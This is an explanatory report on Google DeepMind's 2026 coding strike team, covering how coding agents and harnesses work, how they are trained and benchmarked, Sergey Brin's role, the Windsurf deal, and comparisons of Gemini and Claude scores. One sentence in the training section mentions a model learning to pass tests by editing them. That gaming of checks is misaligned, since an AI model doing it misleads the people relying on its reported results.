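# Google's coding strike team and its effort to catch up with Anthropic in 2026

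## How coding agents work, how they are trained and how they are tested

In April 2026, The Information's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models* reported that Google DeepMind had set up a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to make its Gemini models better at writing software. According to the story's anonymous sources, DeepMind's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than theirs. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* cites one source as saying that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved.

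Google formed Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, in 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Google belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded holding company, so some figures about Google's use of AI appear in Alphabet's reports to investors.

### One agent, one bug

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, using a harness. The harness is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity are all harnesses.

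OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a real bug as an example of a good test task. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a function called `kernS` crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The bug report includes the few lines of code that cause the crash, along with an error message showing that Python tried to read a variable named `kern` before any line had given it a value.

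The harness starts by sending the model the report, the location of the code and a list of tools. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, describes a plain harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. Its tools are a command line, an editor for viewing and changing files, and a way to apply a prepared set of changes. The model replies with some reasoning and one request, such as a search of the whole library for `kernS`. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model then requests the function's code and finds that `kern` gets its value only inside a conditional block, while a later line reads the variable whether or not that block ran.

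Suppose the model's first repair is to set `kern` to an empty string at the top of the function. When the harness reruns the report's example at the model's request, the crash is gone. But Python counts the empty string as part of every string, so the later check for whether `kern` occurs in the text now gives "true" where it should give "false". After rereading the code or getting a failing test result, a good model moves the check inside the block, has the harness run the tests again, and stops.

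The model made every decision in that sequence, and the harness carried them out. The model keeps nothing between turns, so the harness sends it the whole history each time. Epoch AI points out that the total number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million in total over 100 turns, though caching makes the repeated part cheaper. A harness for long jobs must also drop or summarize old material once the history exceeds the model's input limit.

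### Why long tasks separate models

A bug like SymPy's might take an agent ten or twenty turns. Harder jobs take hundreds, and over that many turns a small difference in reliability between models becomes a large difference in how many tasks they finish. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Over ten steps, a model with *p* = 0.99 finishes 90% of its tasks and a model with *p* = 0.995 finishes 95%, a gap that a tester could easily miss. Over 100 steps, the first model finishes about 37% and the second about 61%. Over 300 steps, they finish about 5% and 22%.

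Real agents break both assumptions. They can notice an error and repair it, as in the SymPy case. A model that slips in 1% of its steps but catches half of those slips has an effective *p* of 0.995, the same as a model that slips half as often and never corrects itself. Errors are also not independent. An agent that misreads the bug report on its second step may carry out the next 98 steps correctly and still fail. The formula therefore predicts actual scores poorly, but higher reliability per step probably does raise them, provided that "reliability" includes checking one's own work.

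Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, provides some evidence for this. Its team reported that two Anthropic models scored 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, whose runs go on for hundreds of steps. The wider gap fits the arithmetic, but the newer tasks are also harder in ways other than length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Datacurve, which has an interest in the question because it makes its own coding test, also finds that larger tasks spread out models that score close together on older tests.

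### How a model learns to code

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and code from a very large collection. In doing so, it learns the grammar of programming languages, how to use popular libraries and what ordinary code looks like. However, most of that code is finished work. Public repositories show the fix a programmer settled on but seldom the failed searches and broken attempts that led to it, which make up an agent's routine work.

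Midtraining partly fills the gap. The model continues to learn by prediction, but from a smaller, selected dataset, such as code and records of agents at work. It therefore sees many tool calls and their results before it has to make any calls itself.

Post-training is the last part of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and finish tasks. For coding, the main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Code suits this method because a computer can score the attempts. In a common version, the trainer takes one bug with its tests and has the agent try to fix it, say, 16 times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so if four pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt is then 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it, and the trainer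 changes the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug. Trainers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Long tasks make all this harder. An attempt may last hours, and a single pass or fail at the end shows little about which of several hundred steps led to the result. The model may also learn to pass the tests without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests.

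This kind of training task has the same parts as a test task: an instruction, a computer to work on and a grader. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) therefore released one piece of software that both runs their benchmark and generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

A large pretraining run ties up a great many chips and happens rarely, but a lab can revise post-training between runs. In a spring 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio and the Gemini API, said that the gains of Gemini 3.5 Flash all came from post-training, and that outsiders who judge a lab to be behind forget where it is in its cycle of pretraining runs. Kilpatrick also argued that it is very hard to train a good model for long coding jobs without a product in which people do such jobs. This was a Google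 employee explaining why Google had been slow, but the reasoning is plausible, since a company with a coding product can see which tasks people bring to it and where the agent fails.

### How the tests score a model

For most of 2025, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers had already fixed these problems and written tests along with the fixes. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. The tester then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the agent has solved the problem, and tests that passed both before and after, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass, and the score is the share of tasks solved. For the SymPy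 bug, the deciding test is a single line that checks whether `kernS` returns the right fraction.

OpenAI made this set in 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench. First, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, and 68% were ruled out, based on their judgments, as vague, unfairly graded or otherwise faulty. The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten of the remaining tasks would take a programmer more than an hour.

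OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one OpenAI model could not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct fixes. Second, every leading model that OpenAI probed could recite details of some tasks or their fixes, because the projects are public and their code ends up in training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the fix down to the line numbers. OpenAI found the same problem in its own model, which makes the finding easier to trust. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks that come partly from companies' private code.

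Benchmark scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on a single run per task varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is chosen. A lead of two or three points, like those companies announce with new models, may therefore be due to chance.

Terminal-Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead, covers a wider range of work. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment and a test script. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent must produce a program smaller than 150 megabytes that classifies Yelp reviews with an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent has not seen. Here too, the agent gets credit only if every test passes.

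Such a test measures a model and a harness together. On version 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro solved 73.9% of the tasks in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, and 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The difference can be much larger: *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points when OpenAI models were moved from Codex to Terminus 2. More time per task closed that gap, so the models had been able to solve the tasks but had run out of time.

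Companies also choose the harnesses they use to test their models. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, uses Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench and an internal version of Antigravity for SWE-bench Pro. For rivals' models, it uses self-reported figures by default.

### Versions of Terminal-Bench

The makers of Terminal-Bench keep revising it, so a percentage score means little without the version number. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives the dates and task counts below. The last column shows how the same model and agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, scored across versions.

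| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, better-checked tasks | no score |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired, more time | 44.5% |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed faulty tasks that the benchmark's team had found in version 2.0. Some depended on outside resources that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and one asked for one database language while its tests expected another. These repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points in Claude Code, but by only 0.9 points in the Terminus 2 harness. As a result, Claude Code, which had scored below Terminus 2 with this model on 2.0, scored above it on 2.1. Across 19 agents, though, Buchanan and colleagues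 found that the ranking barely changed, so comparisons within one version are fairly safe if the harness is the same.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 started over with a call for contributions, aiming for a set of tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30%. Version 4.0 removed tasks that every recent model solved on every try, which lowers scores, and gave agents the same eight hours for every task, which raises them.

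With version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team also adopted a rule for numbering versions. If the first number changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved results, and if only the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 2.1 came before the rule and would have broken it, because it changed the tasks. By November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had moved its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* to version 4.1.

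Two newer tests use longer tasks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, written from scratch for 91 open-source projects so that the solutions could not be in any model's training data. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's graders check what the program does instead of how the agent wrote it. FrontierSWE gives an agent up to 20 hours on each of 34 projects, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, and awards partial credit from 0 to 100%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

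## Google's coding tools and Sergey Brin's return, 2023 to early 2026

Brin and Google's other founder, Larry Page, stopped running Alphabet in late 2019, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took over. In a talk at Stanford University in December 2025, Brin called his retirement "the worst decision". He had planned to study physics in cafés, but the pandemic closed them, and he felt he was losing his sharpness. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he began going to the office occasionally once some employees were back, then spent more and more time on what became Gemini.

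News reports usually tie Brin's return to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Both accounts can be true, because he came back gradually. The Wall Street Journal, in a July 2023 story excerpted in Slashdot's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (2023), reported that he took part in AI meetings in late 2022 and then became more involved. By mid-2023 he was at the Mountain View offices three or four days a week with the researchers building the first Gemini. He discussed loss curves (charts of how a model's prediction error falls during training) with them, held weekly discussions of new research and helped recruit sought-after researchers.

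He did this as a board member with no executive post, though he and Page still held a majority of Alphabet's votes, as Heath pointed out in August 2023 in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*. Brin described his work modestly in a May 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said that he had followed pretraining closely, running "little baby experiments" partly for fun, and had more recently moved to post-training. The code he submitted was minor, and some of it only gave him access to systems he wanted to try. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called Brin's hands-on return "fantastic" in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), though few executives would publicly criticize a founder with that much voting power.

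At Stanford, Brin also explained why Google had fallen behind. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but he said the company didn't take it very seriously, spent too little on computing to scale it up, and was afraid to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", while OpenAI went ahead. Those reasons applied to chatbots in general. Google's trouble with coding also had some causes of its own, which Brin was complaining about by early 2025.

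### The memo of February 2025

On February 26, 2025, Brin posted a memo to the employees who work on Gemini. The full text, which appeared in The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*, begins its list of priorities with "Code matters most". Press coverage mostly focused on working hours. *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025) led with Brin's claim that 60 hours was the "sweet spot" of productivity. Brin also recommended being in the office at least every weekday.

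Brin reasoned that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most mental work), would arrive when AI began to improve itself. He expected that people would have to help a great deal at first, so the most important ability in the meantime was writing code, because AI research consists largely of code. He also demanded that the models work on Google's own internal code and that the Gemini staff become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using Google's own AI.

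The memo also says that nobody should have to wait 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, Google's system for running programs across its data centers. It recommends that teams try many ideas in small experiments before scaling them up, since working only at large scale leads to minor tweaks and to models that fit the tests too closely. It also says Google should aim for one model that people can prompt for different uses, instead of training separate ones. On that principle, better coding would have to come from Gemini itself and not from a specialized coding model.

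The memo did not change company policy. The New York Times, which broke the story, reported that Google still required three days a week in the office and that a spokeswoman declined to comment (repost of its article, *Sergey Brin Says Google Could Achieve Artificial General Intelligence If Employees Returned*, 2025). But the memo is good evidence of what Brin wanted 14 months before anyone reported a strike team.

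### Gemini on the "no list"

Google's own rules conflicted with at least one of those demands. In the May 2025 interview for the *All-In* podcast, Brin said he was embarrassed to admit that the company had kept a list of what employees could and could not use to write code, and that Gemini was on the "no list" for "really weird reasons", which he didn't specify. He said he got the rule changed after "a big fight" and an appeal to a boss he didn't name, and that it took a shocking amount of time.

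Brin is the only source for this account, which he told as a funny story to a friendly audience. The rule was a page on an internal website, and he said nobody would have enforced it, so it may have stopped few people from using Gemini. He described the dispute as recent, so the page may still have been up when his memo told the Gemini team to code with Google's own AI. The dispute suggests that a founder's voting power counted for less in daily operations than one might expect.

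Brin said in the interview that Google was by then trying to roll out every kind of AI tool to its programmers, including outside products such as the code editor Cursor, to see which ones made people more productive. He had himself used an AI tool to summarize one of the Gemini team's chats and assign everyone a task, then pasted the assignments into the chat without at first saying that AI had written them.

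### The Windsurf deal

On July 11, 2025, Google announced that it was hiring Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the AI coding startup Windsurf, to work at DeepMind, along with co-founder Douglas Chen and some of Windsurf's research staff. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for Windsurf, but its exclusive right to negotiate had run out. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the new hires would advance the company's work in "agentic coding".

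Google licensed some of Windsurf's technology rather than buying the company. Cai, Hu and Lamba, in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, reported for Reuters that Google was paying $2.4 billion in license fees, citing a person familiar with the arrangement. The license was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could go on using and selling the same technology. According to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), Google said it was not taking a stake but declined to discuss other terms.

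Roughly $2.4 billion is a lot to pay for a small group of people and a nonexclusive license. The price suggests that Google thought it lacked people who knew how to build a coding product and did not want to wait while it trained its own.

### Gemini 3 and Antigravity

Four months later, on November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Antigravity, a coding product of the kind Windsurf made. Antigravity looks like an ordinary development environment, the program in which people write and run code, but it adds a separate screen for managing agents. The user describes a task, and agents carry it out and open the result in a browser to check it. In Google's demonstration, an agent built a flight-tracking app and tested it this way. The preview was free. Gemini 3 Pro was the default model, but Gizmodo noted that users could also choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS.

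In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called the model Google's best yet for coding agents and for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and lets the model write it. They gave scores of 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It also took first place on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages. Google DeepMind published a longer comparison with rival models, from which these rows come:

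| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks, in the Terminus 2 harness | 54.2% | 32.6% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python projects, one attempt | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Competition problems (Elo rating) | 2,439 | 1,775 | 1,418 | 2,243 |
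| Vending-Bench 2 | Money at the end of a simulated year in business | $5,478 | $574 | $3,839 | $1,473 |

The improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro was large on every test, but the comparison with rivals depends on the kind of coding. Gemini's biggest lead over Claude was in competition problems, which are short, self-contained puzzles. It led by more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. On repairs to real projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one point higher, but that difference is well within the range of chance for that test, so the result is best read as a tie. Skill at puzzles evidently carried over only weakly to work on existing code.

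The Terminal-Bench result was better for Google. Its model led Claude by 11.4 points when both ran in the same harness, Terminus 2, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. But the result doesn't settle how the two compared in daily use, because Claude's users mostly didn't run it in that harness.

### Why Google seemed to have caught up

Most of the excitement that November was about the model as a whole. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 points on its general index, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 60 and ranked ninth, and said that Google had the most intelligent model "for the first time", VentureBeat reported. Gemini also led LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. Google put the model into its search engine on launch day, which it had never done before, according to *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025).

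OpenAI's reaction suggested that the shift was real. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned employees in a memo that Google's progress could bring "temporary economic headwinds". In early December Altman declared a "code red". Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had done this before. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company declared code reds to get employees to drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal.

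There was also reason to think that Gemini had become better at long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, Gemini 3 Pro ended with 43% more money than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google presented this as evidence that the model could make consistent decisions and stay on task, though the benchmark did not test work on a large codebase.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead in coding lasted about a week. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, from the newsletter The Batch, says that the model ranked first on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but Google's own table puts two rivals slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro used so many tokens that running the Artificial Analysis index on it cost $1,201, more than for any other model except Grok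 4. On a test of factual knowledge, when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test isn't about code, but the same habit would be a problem in a coding agent, which needs to look up missing information instead of guessing.

In an August 2026 article, published by The Business Times as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), Reuters reported that Gemini "briefly overtook competitors" in November 2025, until new models from Anthropic and OpenAI left Google catching up again. That seems right for AI models in general, but "overtook" overstates Google's position in coding, where it led clearly on one major agent test and tied on another.

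Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. According to Claw Times, Google reported scores of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures need some caution because Claw Times is a weak source that wrongly dates the whole Gemini 3 family to April 2026. If they are right, the model gained 14.3 percentage points over Gemini 3 Pro on Terminal-Bench but only 4.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where little room for improvement remained and memorized fixes had made scores hard to trust.

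### Too many coding products

By then, programmers who wanted to use Gemini had a confusing choice of tools. *Start building with Gemini 3* directed developers to five Google products, and Google had others, such as Jules and Gemini Code Assist.

| Product | What it is | Part of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Development environment for managing agents | Probably Google DeepMind |
| AI Studio | Website for trying Gemini and building apps from a prompt | Google DeepMind |
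| Gemini CLI | Agent for the command line | Not named in the launch posts |
| Jules | Agent that works on a project in the background, on Google's computers | Google Labs, which makes experimental products |
| Android Studio | Development environment for Android apps | Android |
| Vertex AI | Platform for companies that build on Google's models | Google Cloud |
| Gemini Code Assist | Coding assistant inside other companies' editors | Google Cloud |

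The entry for Antigravity is inferred from the Windsurf team's move to DeepMind to work on coding agents. Some overlap among the tools was reasonable, since a person writing an Android app and a bank managing hundreds of programmers need different things. But Antigravity, Gemini CLI and Jules all did roughly the same job, which was to take a coding task and have an agent carry it out.

If Kilpatrick is right that a good coding model depends on a product people use for long jobs, the split probably hurt Google's models as well as its customers. It divided those users among several products, and Google could see only some of its agents' failures in each. Many developers also used Gemini in other companies' tools, such as Cursor and GitHub, whose harnesses Google did not control. Google later moved toward a shared harness. After its developer conference in May 2026, Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital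 that Antigravity's harness would also run agents in Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio.

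## Anthropic's lead in coding by April 2026

Anthropic sold one main coding agent, Claude Code, which it opened to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's run-rate revenue (a recent period's sales, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year) was over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Weekly users had also doubled since January 1, and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Anthropic cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub, double the share a month earlier.

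The whole company was growing at a similar pace. Its run-rate revenue was $1 billion in January 2025, according to The Next Web, and about $9 billion at the end of that year. It reached $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $30 billion by April 6, when Anthropic (2026) also said that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on its models, twice as many as in February. Companies have reason to choose flattering figures for such announcements, but Anthropic later had to report its sales to regulators. Its IPO filing shows $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026), which fits the earlier figures if sales kept rising steeply after April.

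Claude Code accounted for about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February. That understates the importance of coding, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools, such as Cursor. But an earlier start or a better harness can raise revenue even if the underlying model is no better than a rival's.

### The scores in February

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), confirms the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that Claw Times attributed to Google. It also lists the older Gemini 3 Pro at 56.9% on Terminal-Bench, up from 54.2% in Google's launch post, so the new model's gain was 11.6 points rather than 14.3.

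| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.0% | no score |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 54.2% | no score | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in Terminus 2 | 68.5% | 65.4% | 54.0% | 64.7% |
| MCP Atlas (work that needs several tools) | 69.2% | 59.5% | 60.6% | no score |
| APEX-Agents (long professional tasks) | 33.5% | 29.8% | 23.0% | no score |
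| GDPval-AA (expert office work, Elo rating) | 1,317 | 1,606 | 1,462 | no score |

Claude's lead of 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified is one task out of 500. If each task has an 80% chance of success, luck typically moves a score by about 1.8 points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)) and the difference between two such scores by about 2.5 points. A tester would need roughly 300,000 tasks to establish a difference of 0.2 points with 95% confidence.

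That calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models faced the same tasks, and tasks that both solved or both failed don't affect the difference between their scores. If Claude alone solved 26 tasks and Gemini alone solved 25, the standard error of the difference would be √51 / 500, or 1.4 points, still seven times the gap.

Google's lead on Terminal-Bench is not much more certain. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and Gemini's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to fewer than three tasks. Vals AI, which tested the models itself in Terminus 2, found a larger lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57, and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 solved 52 each. Gemini's eight-task lead over Opus 4.6 could still be luck, though it is consistent with Google's result. Gemini was also cheaper, at $0.52 per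 task compared with $1.14 for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 scored 58.4% in Vals AI's test and 65.4% in Google's table, a seven-point difference for the same model in the same harness, so smaller gaps between models on this test are weak evidence that one is better. But it is fair to say that until mid-April, the standard coding benchmarks gave no reason to think Claude was better than Gemini.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview

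In the second week of April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky for general release because of its skill at cybersecurity. On April 16 it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company publicly conceded the new model did not match Mythos Preview. Still, Anthropic's chart showed Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a number of key benchmarks.

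Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* takes most of the scores below from Anthropic's system card, and claudefa.st's *Claude Opus 4.7 vs GPT-5.4* attributes the Mythos Preview scores to a system card too.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no score | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
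| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.1 points. Even on a test with only 500 tasks, that gap would be more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. Mythos Preview scored 13.5 points higher than Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were again within a point of each other.

The SWE-bench Verified column is less reliable. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks, or 25 to 50, contain errors. Mythos Preview failed only about 30, so its score is close to the highest a model could get without memorized answers, or possibly above it. Leaked answers can also raise scores substantially. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that its reviewers considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5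 could also reproduce a programmer's comment from one of the fixes word for word. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held up after it removed the tasks that showed signs of memorization, but it did not check the lead over Gemini in this way.

Opus 4.7 was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at repairing large existing projects, but the two were about equal at command-line work. In Vals AI's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.7 solved 61 tasks, one more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

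On April 21, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind in coding tools and that concern was growing at DeepMind in particular. Opus 4.7 had been out for five days, so the worry must have built up largely while the public version of Claude was Opus 4.6, which Gemini matched on the usual tests.

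### Why Google's researchers could still rate Claude higher

Claude may have been better at long tasks, which the older benchmarks barely cover. The best-known independent measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length means how long a skilled person takes to do the task, not how long the agent works. METR has people do the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length.

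Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the results, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

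At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 could handle tasks almost twice as long as Gemini could, but at an 80% success rate, Gemini could handle longer tasks. The order reverses because Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Curves drawn through these points cross at tasks of about two and a quarter hours, where each model succeeds about 73% of the time. Gemini does better on shorter tasks and Opus 4.6 on longer ones. On an eight-hour task, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 56% of the time and Gemini about 45%.

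This is the pattern one would expect if Google's researchers were right about long jobs and the ordinary benchmarks were right about short ones, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so the top end of the curve depends on a small number of tasks. Understanding AI reports that METR's staff urged caution about the Opus 4.6 figure. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that includes the Mythos estimate, and it had published no figure for Opus 4.7. The time horizons therefore make it only somewhat more likely that Claude was better at long tasks.

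They don't support the idea that Claude was more reliable. A model that people can trust to finish routine jobs should have a long 80% horizon, and Gemini's was slightly longer than Opus 4.6's, though the difference was again within the range of chance. Some of Anthropic's customers praised the reliability of Opus 4.7. Notion's Sarah Sachs said it made a third as many tool errors as Opus 4.6 and kept going after tool failures that used to stop the older model. But Anthropic selected these remarks for its launch page, most of them compare one Claude model with another, and none mentions Gemini.

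Skill with tools is even less likely to explain the gap. On MCP Atlas, where a model must combine several tools to finish a job, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by almost ten points. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the two tied at 99.3% on telecom problems, and Claude led by 1.1 points on retail ones. These are Google's own figures, and choosing the right tool in a test is easier than choosing it at the 200th step of a coding job. Still, a general weakness with tools would probably have shown up in these results.

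Claude may also have been better at working out what people want. Benchmarks are bad at measuring this because their makers try to make each task unambiguous. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when assessed on their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. An agent can pass every test and still write code that a colleague would reject, perhaps because it duplicates an existing function or changes files nobody asked it to touch. Two models with the same test score could differ a good deal in how often they write such code.

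The evidence on this point is indirect, but some of it comes from Google. Its model card shows Opus 4.6 leading Gemini 3.1 Pro by 289 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in fields such as finance and law. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about 84% of the points. This is the most lopsided result against Gemini in the table, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored even higher than Opus. Most of the tasks don't involve coding, but they require a finished piece of work, as an employer would. Sachs also called Opus 4.7 the first model to pass Notion's tests of "implicit need", which presumably check whether a model does what a user needs but hasn't spelled out.

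A good survey of programmers who had used both models would help here. Heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* cites Stack Overflow's annual survey of 49,000 people, but that survey doesn't compare the two. It found that 46% of developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools in general.

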